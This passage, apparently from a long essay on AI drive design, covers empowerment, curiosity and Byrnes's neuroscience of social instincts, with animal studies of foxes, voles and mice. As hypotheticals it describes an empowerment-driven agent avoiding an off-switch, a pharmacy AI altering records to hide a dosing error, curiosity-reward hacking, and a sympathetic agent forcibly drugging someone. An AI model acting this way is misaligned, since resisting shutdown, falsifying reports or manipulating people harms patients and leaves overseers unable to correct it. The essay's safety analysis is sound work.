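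Now suppose one square holds a switch that turns the agent off. Once it is off, nothing it tries can make a difference, so it has only one possible future and the formula gives log₂ 1 = 0. The agent will avoid this square for the same reason it avoids corners, only more strongly. It will do so even though nobody gave it a fear of death and the formula contains no term for damage or time spent alive.

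The strength of this wish depends on how far ahead the agent looks. An agent that looks only one step ahead will notice the switch only when standing next to it. Researchers therefore often count what an agent could reach through a sequence of actions. With two steps, the agent could reach 13 squares from the open grid (3.70 bits) but only 6 from the corner (2.58 bits). A machine that looks a year ahead has a reason to prevent a permanent shutdown next month. It might accept being off for one night, because it could still reach nearly all the same futures in the morning.

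The drive covers much more than survival. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) observe that most people would rather be rich, healthy and free, and argue that, other things being equal, it is better to keep one's options open. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes the hope of unifying drives as different as making money, leading a gang and keeping blood sugar at a good level.

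Safety researchers will recognise the money and the gang from the argument about instrumental convergence. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* criticises that argument. Even if he is right, a machine with an empowerment drive would still seek control, because control is its goal and not just a means to one.

### Which drives serve a designer best

Despite this danger, a designer may have good reason to include drives that have little to do with the agent's task. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) separated the agent's reward from its "fitness", the score by which evolution or a designer would judge its whole life. They searched for the reward function that led to the highest average fitness across a range of environments.

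In one experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a 6 × 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating raised its fitness, but it couldn't eat while thirsty, and after each drink it had a 10% chance at every step of becoming thirsty again. Researchers tested 3,240 reward functions. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so it mildly penalised thirst even though drinking didn't itself raise fitness. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalised thirst. But when relief from thirst was too rewarding, agents drank at the expense of eating.

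The same group found that play can be useful. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues put two boxes on a similar grid and tried 54,000 reward functions. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's life and held food for the next 10,000. The best reward function made hunger slightly less unpleasant while a box was opening. Agents with this reward played with the empty boxes, so they already knew how to reach and open them when the food arrived. Some other reward functions got agents to keep both boxes open even more often, but those agents neglected to eat.

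The difference was largest in a third experiment, where a worm lay hidden at the end of one of three corridors. When the agent ate it, a new worm appeared at one of the other two ends. The agent could see a worm only when standing on it. Its reward combined a bonus for eating with a bonus for novelty, calculated as 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same place. Singh and colleagues report these averages over lives of 10,000 steps:

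| Reward function | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.086 |
| None (random behaviour) | 0 | 0 | 60.51 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.70 |

An agent motivated only by worms ate about one worm in its life. It kept expecting food where it had found food before, and got stuck. The best agent gave novelty nearly seven times as much weight as eating.

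These are tiny worlds with simple agents. The paper explains that such drives make up for an agent's limitations, such as a short life or a poor model of the world. It quotes the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argued that a creature with a perfect understanding of the world would do best with only a wish for descendants. A very capable machine should therefore need less help from curiosity, which fits Byrnes's suspicion that curiosity matters mainly early on. But a built-in reward doesn't disappear once it has served its purpose, so a designer who uses curiosity in a machine's early development may want to reduce it later.

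### The noisy television

Curiosity can work well alone. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) trained agents whose only reward was prediction error, and they learned to play many Atari games. In two-player Pong, where both sides were curious, they learned to keep up long rallies.

The same study tested a well-known thought experiment by putting a television in a maze and giving the agents an action that switched it to a random channel. The agents could not learn to predict the next channel, so their prediction error never faded. The television drastically slowed their learning, although in long runs some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

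*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classes this as reward hacking. The designer wants the agent to gather valuable information and uses prediction error as a stand-in for that value. In front of the television, the error is as high as it can be, but the agent learns nothing of value. A reward for clean pharmacy records has the same kind of flaw, except that here the agent exploits its own ignorance.

One old remedy is to reward the agent for reducing its errors, so that it gets no reward from anything it cannot learn. Another is to have it ignore whatever its own actions don't affect. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs* explains that the second remedy fails if the agent has a remote control, because its actions then affect the screen. *BAMDP Shaping* suggests rewarding only the change in error from one moment to the next. The agent would gain reward when it turned to the television and lose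 it when it looked away, so it would gain nothing by continuing to watch.

In April 2026, *Curiosity-Critic* tested several curiosity rewards on a 30 × 30 grid. One half was predictable. In the other half, every visit produced 200 fresh coin tosses, so the lowest achievable prediction error there was about 7.07. After 35,000 steps, agents with one of Schmidhuber's 1991 rewards had an average error of 7.114 on the predictable half, as bad as if that half were random too. Agents with his other reward from that year got down to 2.939. So the choice of formula matters a great deal, even between two rewards that are both called curiosity.

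Empowerment avoids the random television because the formula subtracts variation due to chance, but a different television could still trap the agent. If a remote control reliably selects any of 100 channels, and the agent counts each picture as a different situation, its empowerment on the sofa is log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits, almost three times as much as on the open grid. Belikov points out that an agent could stay in a fairly small area as long as it had many situations to switch between.

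### Is control the basic human drive?

Jacob Cannell thinks drives of this kind explain most human motivation. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022), he argues that much of the complexity of human values grows out of simple beginnings, just as the adult brain's complexity grows out of simple learning algorithms and a lot of data. He thinks even fun comes from empowerment. He includes "almost" in the title because creatures driven only by empowerment would never mate, so he adds sexual attraction, along with the empathy and love that tie people to their families and allies.

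The LessWrong commenter who argued with Byrnes about paperclips holds a similar view. He calls curiosity and empowerment the simplest human drives and argues that a general intelligence can hardly do without them. The real world, unlike a video game, doesn't provide a running score, so an agent with a distant goal needs something to guide it in the meantime. These drives will help with nearly any such goal because of instrumental convergence. He also thinks empowerment explains why people avoid death, even though no baby is born knowing what death is, and why we learn so quickly what money is for.

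There is good evidence that exploration, at least, is innate. Singh and colleagues list many findings against the psychologist Clark Hull's view that all motivation comes from bodily needs, either directly or through learned associations. Hungry rats sometimes explore instead of eating, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach a new place. Monkeys press a bar just to look out of a window. Children explore so soon after birth that they have had little chance to associate exploring with food. This evidence supports empowerment less strongly, since a monkey that works at a latch for hours may enjoy either learning how the latch works or being able to open it.

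Byrnes accepts the need for curiosity but not for a separate drive for control. A curious machine would discover that money and tools are useful, and would want them as a means to its other goals. He thinks curiosity also needs some direction. A curious machine could study the arrangement of pebbles forever, or run a simple program called Rule 110 in its head and watch the endlessly complex patterns, so he would add a drive to pay attention to people.

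The two also disagree about which drives explain which. The commenter derives the human desire for status from empowerment, while Byrnes thinks people want power largely because they want status. Both explanations fit a person who wants power and status, so everyday examples are unlikely to settle the disagreement. The commenter was unsure whether empowerment or some form of curiosity fits human learning better, and mentioned results from Atari and Minecraft that favoured curiosity.

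What babies start with may matter less to a designer than it seems, because even if Byrnes is right that control is only a learned means, a capable machine will probably learn it. Byrnes and the commenter both expect a machine that seeks control. The commenter calls curiosity and empowerment "completely unsafe by themselves" and compares this with evolution, which had to add other drives.

### Empowering people instead

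A drive for its own empowerment would make a machine dangerous, so a designer might instead reward it for empowering people. Byrnes considers this idea in his 2026 post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. In everyday speech, empowering someone means helping her get what she wants, but a clever machine could change what she wants. Byrnes is looking for a precise way to tell good advice from manipulation, and thinks there may not be one.

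Byrnes traces the difficulty to our intuitions about free will. We think of a choice as a person's own if it starts with her and has no earlier cause. If Bob lies to her about what a button does and she presses it, we say Bob was really responsible. Yet all her choices have causes, including her upbringing and whatever she read this morning. The better a machine understands those causes, the less use it will have for a concept of manipulation that depends on ignoring them. He also rejects the rule that the machine must never change what people want, because even telling someone a fact can do that.

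The formula for empowerment doesn't solve this problem. Belikov notes that empowerment depends on the situation, how the world works and which actions are available, but not on how the agent chooses among them (its policy). Suppose a machine persuades a woman to give up a medical career and collect bottle caps. She can still do everything she could before, so her empowerment stays the same. A machine that maximised her empowerment would therefore have no reason to leave her ambitions alone.

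Byrnes reads Cannell as hoping that a machine will learn what it means to avoid being manipulated and then apply the idea to people. He doubts this would work. A machine that wants paperclips will resist any change to its goals because a change would mean fewer paperclips. It has no experience of being a person who is still working out what she wants from life. In the comments, Cannell denies that this was his argument and agrees that self-empowerment by itself produces "sociopathic dangerous AGI". He also accepts that a machine working for human empowerment might sometimes find manipulation the best method, but says that any approach to alignment faces this trade-off, as parents do with their children.

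Other commenters find Byrnes too pessimistic. One argues that people can draw the line case by case, with decent results, even if no formula exists. This seems reasonable for an obvious lie, but less so for a machine that shifts our standards a little each year, which is the case that worries Byrnes. His argument shows that a designer can't yet write human empowerment as a reward function, not that it is a bad aim.

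### Would it help if the machine could have enough?

Curiosity never runs out for good, because an agent that gets bored of one rattle then wants another. More control is also always worth something to the agent, though empowerment grows slowly. Doubling the number of futures the agent can reach always adds one bit of empowerment, whether it starts with a thousand or a million, so each further bit takes twice as many new futures as the last.

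A bodily set point looks safer. The robot with its battery at 80% gains nothing by charging further. It also gains nothing by draining the battery in order to recharge it, since it would lose 30 points by dropping to 50% and gain the same 30 by recharging.

Planning ahead causes trouble because it gives the robot a reason to protect its supply even when it needs nothing, as with the machine whose only goal was a thousand paperclips a day. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a power cut next month will empty the robot's battery, leaving it 80 points from its set point. Its expected distance from the set point is then 1.6 points. Building a generator that reduces the chance to 0.1% would lower the expected distance to 0.08 points.

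A second generator could gain it at most another 0.08. If the effort of building one counts as a loss of 0.1, the robot will build the first and then stop. If it becomes so capable that the effort counts as a loss of only 0.01, it may well build the second too. Satiety therefore limits a machine best when further precautions take a lot of effort, and they take less as the machine gets more capable. A designer could also cap empowerment at, say, 20 bits, or about a million futures, but the machine would then try to protect those futures.

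There is little direct evidence on whether satiety makes agents safer. The agents in experiments by Singh and his colleagues felt full for only one step after each meal, so the experiments show little about what a contented agent does with its time. Animals give some reason for caution, since Singh and his colleagues note that they will eagerly eat food that does nothing for their bodily needs and will work for electrical stimulation of the brain when they lack nothing.

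Bodily needs might be more useful for limiting other drives. A curious agent that must eat can't watch television forever. Belikov proposes testing this in a world with limited energy, where an agent that settled into a pointless routine would run out of fuel. Such a world might well stop an agent from watching television endlessly, and it would also give the agent a practical reason to collect fuel.

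### The pharmacy case with curiosity and control

Now suppose a brain with only these three drives runs the hospital pharmacy. It has found last week's dosing error, which nobody else will ever discover.

Its bodily needs hardly matter here, because its power supply is the same whether it confesses or not, and nothing links its needs to the patient's. Curiosity gives it a reason to find out how the error happened, but it can do that privately. It might enjoy the surprises of a formal review, but it might equally enjoy finding out what a slightly larger dose would do.

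The drive for control makes the brain's choice easier to predict. Suppose the brain can now handle a prescription in 64 different ways (6 bits). If it reports the error, the hospital may restrict it to 16 (4 bits). Altering the file removes none of its options, so it does that instead. But it will probably keep an accurate copy for itself, because staying in control requires knowing what really happened.

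## How evolution may have built human social drives

As a child, the pastry chef baked partly because it delighted her grandmother. The drives described so far don't explain this very well. Curiosity might lead a child to study her grandmother's face, and hunger might lead her to keep her grandmother in a good mood so that she gets fed, but neither would make her value her grandmother's pleasure in itself. Most people do value other people's pleasure this way, at least with some people and some of the time. The human brain is therefore the one working example of a highly capable mind that is sometimes kind for its own sake. People are also sometimes spiteful, so a designer would want to know how the kindness works before copying it.

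Like curiosity, social drives may make up for poor planning. Byrnes compares them with pain. People who can't feel pain are often careless with their bodies, even though they know an injury will harm them later. Similarly, someone who enjoys being liked will keep friends whom a person seeking only personal advantage would lose through laziness. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, and Byrnes doubts that it applies to a machine that plans much better than we do.

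### The symbol grounding problem

Genes can easily make sugar rewarding because they build a route from the tongue to the brainstem, which lets the steering subsystem detect when a child is eating something sweet. Making a grandmother's pleasure rewarding is harder because no receptor detects it. The child's knowledge that her grandmother is pleased is a learned pattern in her cortex, like a mouse's concept of a hawk. Byrnes compares such patterns to a vast number of unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". The steering subsystem somehow has to react to the entry that stands for her grandmother's pleasure.

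Knowing a pattern's rough location in the cortex would be only limited help to an innate circuit. Genes route sound to one part of the cortex and vision to another, so the circuit could in principle distinguish a pattern in speech from a pattern in what the child sees. But "your grandmother loved the tart" and "the postman loved the tart" are both speech, so this wouldn't help the circuit tell them apart, even though the child cares much more about what the grandmother thinks.

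A learning algorithm can't find the right entry on its own either. To learn to recognise a happy friend, it would need a signal that was on exactly when the friend was happy. Only the cortex has that information, and it is unlabelled there, so a solution has to start from something cruder that genes can build.

### From a face to a reward

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes a solution that starts with detectors in the brainstem for other members of the same species, or conspecifics. In people, these would respond to faces, voices, touch and a human way of walking. They detect fairly simple patterns, so they make mistakes. Byrnes suggests that they all switch on a single signal in the steering subsystem, which he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag, shortened here to "person flag".

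In Byrnes's account, merely thinking of her grandmother can also switch on the child's person flag, even when there is no face to detect. This happens through short-term predictors, his term for small learning circuits found mostly in the amygdala and parts of the striatum. Each one learns to predict a particular innate signal from patterns it receives from the cortex. Because the face detector has often fired while the child's cortex was representing her grandmother, a predictor learns to fire at the thought of her, which triggers the flag. The same mechanism would explain why a man who hears that there is a spider behind him feels afraid before he sees it.

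The predictor has to connect the person flag with the person who triggered it. Suppose the child is daydreaming about the seaside when her grandmother walks in. If the predictor learned from whatever she was thinking at that instant, it would connect the flag with the sea. Byrnes thinks an orienting reflex prevents this by turning the child's eyes and head towards her grandmother, so that for a moment her cortex has to represent what she is looking at.

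Normally, when the child attends to her own feelings, her cortex's representation of them has to match the signals coming from her body. In the most original step of the proposal, Byrnes suggests that the person flag briefly withdraws attention from those signals. The representation can then settle on whatever fits the rest of the scene, which is a smiling grandmother. The child has learned from experience that smiles go with pleasure, so her concept of pleasure becomes weakly active. A second predictor, which learned from her own pleasures to respond to this concept, sends a signal down to the steering subsystem. Because the signal arrives while the person flag is on, the steering subsystem can treat the pleasure as someone else's.

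This echo lasts a fraction of a second and doesn't require the child to imagine her grandmother's point of view. The steering subsystem has innate signals for pleasure, pain and arousal but none for things like saxophones, so on this theory a social drive can respond directly to what another person feels, but not to what that person sees or thinks.

The second predictor must stop learning during the echo. To use made-up numbers, suppose the child sees her grandmother smile, and the predictor outputs 0.3 while the child's own pleasure is 0. The error is −0.3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the output would drop to 0.27 after one smile and to less than 0.002 after fifty, and the child would have learned not to respond to other people's smiles. If the learning rate is 0 whenever she isn't attending to her own body, the output stays at 0.3. Byrnes uses this argument against the hope that empathy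 will appear by itself in any mind that has similar concepts for "my pain" and "your pain". The similarity would help at first, but ordinary learning would soon teach the mind to respond to them differently.

The steering subsystem still has to turn the echo into a reward. Leaving out much of the detail, we can write Byrnes's rule as

r = a × f × p

Here p is how pleased the other person seems, with a negative value for displeasure. The friend-or-enemy setting f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is the child's own arousal, which depends on how much seems to be at stake. If her grandmother looks delighted and p is 2, f is 1 and a is 1.5, the reward is 3. If a boy who bullies her looks equally delighted, f is −1 and the reward is −3. If he then drops his ice cream and p falls to −2, the reward is 3. When a stranger looks delighted, the child's a might be only 0.2, so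 the reward is small. Simple multiplication is only an approximation, and Byrnes thinks very high arousal can also be unpleasant in itself.

Byrnes doesn't have a full account of what determines f. One guess is that people drift towards "friend" when good things happen around them. In *Social drives 2*, he gives the example of two sisters, Alice and Beth, whose parents have to pick one dinner for everybody. Alice wants pizza and Beth asks for sushi. Beth is making Alice's evening worse, so Alice's brain moves Beth a little towards "enemy", by a mechanism Byrnes says he hasn't worked through.

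### Four drives from one circuit

Byrnes calls this the "compassion / spite circuit", and he thinks it also produces the wish to be liked, with no extra parts. The detectors respond strongly when someone turns to face us, looks us in the eye or calls out to us, and at such moments that person is usually thinking about us. The child's circuit is therefore often most active when her grandmother is thinking about her. Because the reward tends to come when her grandmother is pleased with her, she learns to want that as well as her grandmother's happiness.

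*Social drives 1* (2025) sorts the circuit's rewards into four kinds:

| | The other person is thinking about me | The other person is not thinking about me |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Approval Reward: I want my friends to like me and be impressed by me | Sympathy Reward: I want my friends to be happy and not to suffer |
| **Enemy** | Provocation Reward: I want to pick fights with my enemies | Schadenfreude Reward: I want my enemies to suffer and not to be happy |

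The four names refer to groups of situations in which the circuit gives a reward, so we shouldn't expect to find four separate patches of brain tissue. A designer might want to copy only the first two. But all four depend on the same parts, so the designer couldn't simply delete the bottom row and would have to keep f from ever becoming negative.

Byrnes derives both compassion and the craving for approval from one circuit. He argues that they don't always go together because the mixture depends on when the circuit fires. Someone who barely reacts to a voice across the room, but reacts strongly to eye contact, will get most of her social rewards when other people are thinking about her, and so will care more about approval. He suggests the opposite for many autistic people, who may react readily to people in the distance but find eye contact so overwhelming that they avoid it, and so get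 relatively little Approval Reward. He also predicts that thrill-seekers and others with low arousal will care about status more than compassion, but says that he hasn't checked.

Brain scans suggest that an enemy's misfortune can be rewarding. When Red Sox and Yankees fans watched baseball plays in a scanner, the rival team's failures activated the ventral striatum, a region associated with pleasure, even when the rival was playing another team. Fans with a stronger response also said they were more likely to be aggressive towards a rival fan. This fits Schadenfreude Reward, but it would also fit almost any theory in which people enjoy seeing a rival lose.

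### How much of this is conjecture

Byrnes is less confident about the later parts of his argument. He regards the innate detectors, the short-term predictors and the two subsystems as solid, although they rest on a claim about learning from scratch that other researchers dispute. He feels "pretty good" about the shifts of attention and the echo, but calls the circuit itself speculative and "oversimplified at best". His latest version, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), is a preprint. He has no firm location for the person flag or the friend-or-enemy setting, though he would guess that the flag is among the small groups of cells in the medial preoptic area, part of the hypothalamus.

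One reader objected that a predictor would learn about everything in view, so a woman who once saw a spider land on an exercise bike would become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes accepts that she would learn a slight fear of them, but expects it to be too weak to notice and to fade as she encounters harmless bikes. Another reader asked how the steering subsystem could recognise that someone saying "hey" is trying to get our attention, since it doesn't understand words. The sudden start of a voice might be a sufficient cue in some cases, but not in all.

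A simpler theory is that we have innate responses to smiles, frowns and tones of voice, and need no echo. The reader who proposed this also doubted that "she's happy" has enough in common with the experience of happiness to set off the same predictor. Byrnes replies that the two only have to overlap, as "I am juggling" and "you are juggling" do. He also points out that blind people seem to have normal social intuitions, which they could hardly get from faces. That is a good argument against a theory based on faces alone, but it doesn't rule out innate responses to voices, since blind people can still hear a laugh or a sob.

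There is some evidence that rats show flexible kindness. Márquez and colleagues found in 2015 that rats in a T-shaped maze chose the arm that helped another rat. Bartal and colleagues found in 2014 that rats freed others from restraints, but only those they felt friendly towards. Byrnes admits that his circuit isn't needed to explain either result. Perhaps a contented rat instead squeaks in a certain way, and other rats innately like the squeak.

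An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would teach a rat that a blue light means relief from something unpleasant, then let it choose whether to switch on the same light for a silent companion in the same situation. If the echo exists, the light should remind the rat of relief and make helping rewarding. If rats helped only when they could hear or smell an innate sign of relief, that would be evidence against the echo, at least in rats. Byrnes could still argue that it evolved later, in our ancestors.

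The person flag is easier to test. Byrnes recommends finding one of the innate detectors, such as the one for faces, and tracing where its signals go. If the detectors for faces, voices and touch shared no target, there would be no single flag. If they shared one, researchers could silence it in mice or rats. On his theory, the animals should then stop responding to their companions' feelings but still enjoy their own food. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain, which Byrnes thinks is possible within years, would make the search much faster.

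Other tests would be less decisive. One reader thought the theory implied that a person who saw no human face for months would lose all fellow feeling. Byrnes says it makes no firm prediction about this, because the cortex's concepts might stay stable for much longer. His answer is reasonable, since adults can recall events from decades ago, but it removes one possible way to disprove the theory.

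### Foxes bred for tameness

The following experiments test the broader idea behind Byrnes's circuit, that a change in an animal's innate circuitry can change its social motives, but they don't test the circuit itself.

In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness. He believed that tameness mattered more than any other quality for an animal adapting to life among people, and that selecting for it would change the hormones and brain chemicals that govern behaviour (Trut, 1999, *Early Canid Domestication*). He started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms, and his team tested foxes by putting a hand into the cage. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports that the team allowed only about 5% of the males and 20% of the females in each generation to breed.

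By the sixth generation, some foxes whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters as dogs do. These "elite" foxes, as the team called them, made up 2% of the tame foxes at that point and later about 70%, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. To separate genes from upbringing, the team transplanted fetuses between tame and aggressive mothers, and the pups behaved like their genetic mothers.

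*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces the foxes in Belyaev's taming experiment to stock that fur farmers in eastern Canada had bred since the late 1800s. Those foxes were already unusually friendly, and Belyaev picked exceptionally calm ones. This history contradicts much of the popular story, in which ten generations turned wild foxes into something close to dogs, with floppy ears, curly tails and patchy coats as by-products. Several of those traits had appeared in Canada before the experiment began, and they were uncommon even among the tame foxes. About 9% had curled tails and 12% had pale patches, against 1% for each in the unselected foxes. With so few animals breeding, chance alone could produce differences of that size.

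*Defining the domestication syndrome* replies that these critics set their criteria too strictly, and that a small core of traits does accompany domestication. But it agrees that there is little evidence that the same genes cause both tameness and the other traits.

The argument over ears and tails hardly affects the question of drives, because Lord and colleagues accept that the tame foxes have heritable differences in social development. It does change what we can conclude from the experiment's speed. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* points out that the fast response in the first ten generations strongly suggests the founders already carried the relevant genetic variation. When Belyaev tried the same experiment with wild river otters that weren't used to people, few of them bred and the experiment ended. The foxes therefore show that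 selection can greatly change existing motives in a few decades, but not that it can build a new one in that time.

It is also unclear which motive changed. The tame foxes release less of the stress hormone ACTH, and *Fear and Foxes* notes that reduced fear is common in domesticated species. Their critical period for socialisation, when young foxes form attachments most easily, is also timed differently. A pup that meets people before it learns to fear them may grow fond of them through ordinary fox sociability. In that case, breeders removed an obstacle to friendliness but changed the friendly drive itself very little.

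### Voles and their receptors

Prairie voles, small North American rodents, form lasting pairs, whereas the closely related meadow voles are promiscuous. Part of the difference seems to depend on the hormone vasopressin. Prairie voles have many receptors for it in the ventral pallidum, part of the brain's reward system. According to Sonne and Gash (2018), in *Psychopathy to Altruism*, these receptors are necessary for pair bonding because they activate the reward circuitry during mating.

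In 2004 Miranda Lim, Larry Young and colleagues used a virus to carry extra copies of the receptor gene into the same part of the brain in male meadow voles. The researchers housed each male with a female and later let him choose between her and a stranger. The treated males preferred their partner much more strongly than untreated males did.

The virus didn't have to supply much to make meadow voles more faithful, because they already make vasopressin, find mating rewarding and can recognise other voles. The added receptors probably strengthened a connection between these existing abilities. The same gene would presumably not have made an animal more faithful if it couldn't tell one female from another.

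The evidence that oxytocin, a related hormone, was needed for bonding once seemed even stronger. Many experiments with drugs that block its receptors had suggested that prairie voles couldn't bond without it. In 2023 Kristen Berendzen, Devanand Manoli and colleagues used gene editing to produce three separate lines of prairie voles without working oxytocin receptors. Both sexes still preferred their partners to strangers and raised their young to weaning.

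The results of the drug experiments and the gene editing may both be correct. Voles that lack the receptor from conception might develop another way of bonding, whereas an adult whose receptor is suddenly blocked has no time to adjust. The drugs might also have acted on other receptors, such as those for vasopressin. Either way, a designer should be careful about calling a component necessary because it seems essential when briefly blocked, since it may have a substitute.

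Studies of people suggest the same. Sonne and Gash review research that links variants of both receptor genes to trust and charitable giving, and experiments in which an oxytocin nasal spray made people more trusting or generous. But trials of oxytocin for the social difficulties of autism have found modest benefit or none.

### Parental mice and lonely mice

Breeding and gene transfer work slowly, but optogenetics lets researchers switch chosen brain cells on within moments. They make the cells sensitive to light, then shine light on them through a thin fibre.

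Catherine Dulac's group at Harvard used this method to study parental behaviour. Virgin male mice usually attack pups, whereas mothers and fathers look after them. In 2014 Zheng Wu, Dulac and colleagues identified a set of cells in the medial preoptic area that contain the signalling molecule galanin and were active during parenting in both sexes. When the researchers switched these cells on in virgin males, the males stopped attacking pups and groomed them instead. Destroying the cells made both males and females much worse parents.

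The males could not have learned to act like fathers in the moment it took to turn on the light, so the experiment is unusually good evidence that the hypothalamus contains ready-made circuitry for treating another animal well. But grooming may be closer to a reflex than to a motive, and a machine that comforted people by reflex wouldn't necessarily plan for their welfare.

In a 2018 study from the same laboratory, Johannes Kohl, Dulac and colleagues found that the galanin cells fall into groups that send signals to different parts of the brain. Stimulating one pathway increased grooming. Stimulating another, which leads to a region rich in dopamine cells, made the mice more willing to climb over a barrier to reach pups. Climbing is the better test of motivation because it takes effort. Even the parental "switch" therefore consists of several pathways, and the motivation to be near pups is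 partly separate from the skill of looking after them.

In 2025 Ding Liu, Dulac and colleagues described a neighbouring circuit for loneliness. Mice that have spent time alone seek out company and interact more than usual, much as a hungry animal eats more. The researchers found one group of preoptic cells that was active while a mouse was isolated and promotes the need for company. Another group was active when the mouse rejoined its companions and promotes the sense of having had enough. This resembles the bodily set points described in the previous section, except that it regulates company instead of food.

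The mice could not satisfy this need without touch. Touch is a crude sign of company, but genes can build a detector for it, and a mouse in the wild that gets plenty of touch nearly always has companions. The circuit thus gets around the symbol grounding problem in much the way Byrnes proposes for the first step of his own circuit. It also shows the limits of that step, since a drive for touch doesn't require a mouse to notice how its companions feel. Byrnes counts loneliness as a separate drive with its own circuitry.

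Strains of laboratory mice also differ in how strongly they react to isolation, so genes presumably affect how sociable the drive makes them. Both of Dulac's circuits lie in the region where Byrnes would look for the person flag. This mildly supports his guess, though he chose the region because it has long been linked to social behaviour.

### What psychopathy suggests

We can't ethically breed people for tameness or put viruses into their brains, but people naturally vary a good deal. Sonne and Gash place human behaviour on a spectrum from extreme selfishness to extreme selflessness, with callous psychopaths at one end and people who take great risks for strangers at the other. They report that emotional processing is profoundly muted in psychopaths and enhanced in extreme altruists. Callous, remorseless behaviour can begin as early as age three.

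Byrnes attributes the condition to chronically low arousal. In the formula above, *a* would then be small, so all four social rewards would be weak. Such a person would feel little sympathy and care little for approval, but he wouldn't be especially spiteful. He would also be bored and might look for thrills. This description fits a cold, reckless criminal fairly well. It fits less well for someone who seems to enjoy other people's pain, who may also differ in some other way.

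Some evolutionary psychologists think that psychopathy survives because a few cheats can prosper as long as most people are trusting. Byrnes is mildly sceptical, because everyone in a small band of hunter-gatherers would have known who the cheats were. He thinks it more likely that evolution maintains variation in many personality traits, and that occasionally a child gets an unlucky, extreme combination of them. If so, psychopathy has no single genetic cause, and the designer of an artificial brain can't rule it out by setting one parameter correctly.

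Prison figures show how hard it is to separate drives from circumstances. Psychopaths make up an estimated 16% of male prisoners in the United States, but about 8% of male prisoners and 2% of female prisoners in England and Wales. Sonne and Gash suggest that culture may explain the gap between the countries. Differences in whom each country sends to prison could also contribute. The standard checklist for psychopathy gives a lot of weight to criminal behaviour, so it is poor at identifying psychopaths who have stayed out of jail, some of whom do very well in business or politics.

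Culture affects how people behave. A 1975 study of six cultures recorded altruistic or helpful behaviour in 100% of the children it observed in Kenya and 8% of those in the United States, though nobody supposes that American children lack the innate drives. The children who helped tended to come from families where children had chores and the mother contributed to the income. Sonne and Gash cite a mathematical estimate that culture has more than ten times as much influence as genes on helpfulness at the level of whole populations. This estimate concerns differences between groups, so innate drives could still play a large role in making people capable of kindness.

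### Tuning a drive

The animal experiments are good evidence that innate circuitry sets social motives and that people can change those motives by changing the circuitry. They are much weaker evidence that a single setting controls a motive. The vole gene worked because the rest of the bonding system was already in place, and voles still bonded without a receptor that many researchers had thought essential. Foxes became friendly after strong selection on genes they already had, and the change may have come partly through changes in fear and in the timing of development.

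A designer starting from nothing would have to build the parts that the voles and foxes already had. Before writing code that rewards a machine when a friend is happy, the designer would have to give it ways to pick out people, read their feelings, and decide who is a friend. Byrnes has sketched each of these parts, but no experiment has yet confirmed his sketch of how the brain reads feelings, which is the part kindness depends on most.

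Even with all the parts in place, turning up one of them could have unwelcome effects. If an engineer found his machine too indifferent to people and doubled a, the factor for arousal, its pleasure at a friend's good news would double, but so would its pleasure at an enemy's bad news. If he instead raised f by 1 for everybody, a mild enemy at −0.5 would become a friend at 0.5, but someone the machine hates at −3 would still be an enemy at −2. He could also forbid negative values of f. Evolution never removed them, perhaps because our ancestors had real enemies. The machine would then have sympathy but no spite, a combination untested in foxes, voles or humans.

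## A brain that cares how people feel

The simplest caring design has only Sympathy Reward, which rewards a machine for believing that a friend feels good and punishes it for believing that a friend feels bad. The AI researcher and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton proposed another in August 2025, saying that machines should have a mother's instincts towards people.

### Kindness at human scale

Sympathy Reward readily produces ordinary kindness. A woman who sees her friend in pain feels bad herself, and helping him brings her relief. Because a thought alone can trigger the drive, she also wants to help when she hears that a friend abroad has lost his job. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes suggests that the drive also contributes to a good deal of moral reasoning. When people consider a principle such as preventing suffering in every creature that can feel, it seems right to them, and he thinks Sympathy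 Reward is a large part of the reason.

The kitchen robot with the secret button washed the knife only when its overseer was there. A sympathetic machine would have a reason to wash it even when it is alone, because it would feel bad if it believed people would fall ill.

The drive has drawbacks even in people. An inattentive friend may give others what she would like herself, such as a surprise party for a man who hates parties. Someone who badly wants to comfort the person in front of her may do so in a way that hurts a third person, or that leaves the person she comforts worse off later. Byrnes considers this the main truth in Paul Bloom's 2016 book *Against Empathy*. Sympathy also lets other people manipulate us, since a good actor can get help by looking miserable, and people would soon try this on a machine that dispensed painkillers.

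### Forced happiness

A much more powerful agent with the same drive could do something far worse. Suppose Mara is learning the violin and often finds it frustrating. In made-up numbers, her pleasure averages 2 a day, and a better teacher would raise it to 3. A drip that kept her permanently drugged would give her one day at −5, while she struggled, and then 10 a day. Over 100 days, a sympathetic agent would get a reward of 300 from the teacher and 985 from the drip.

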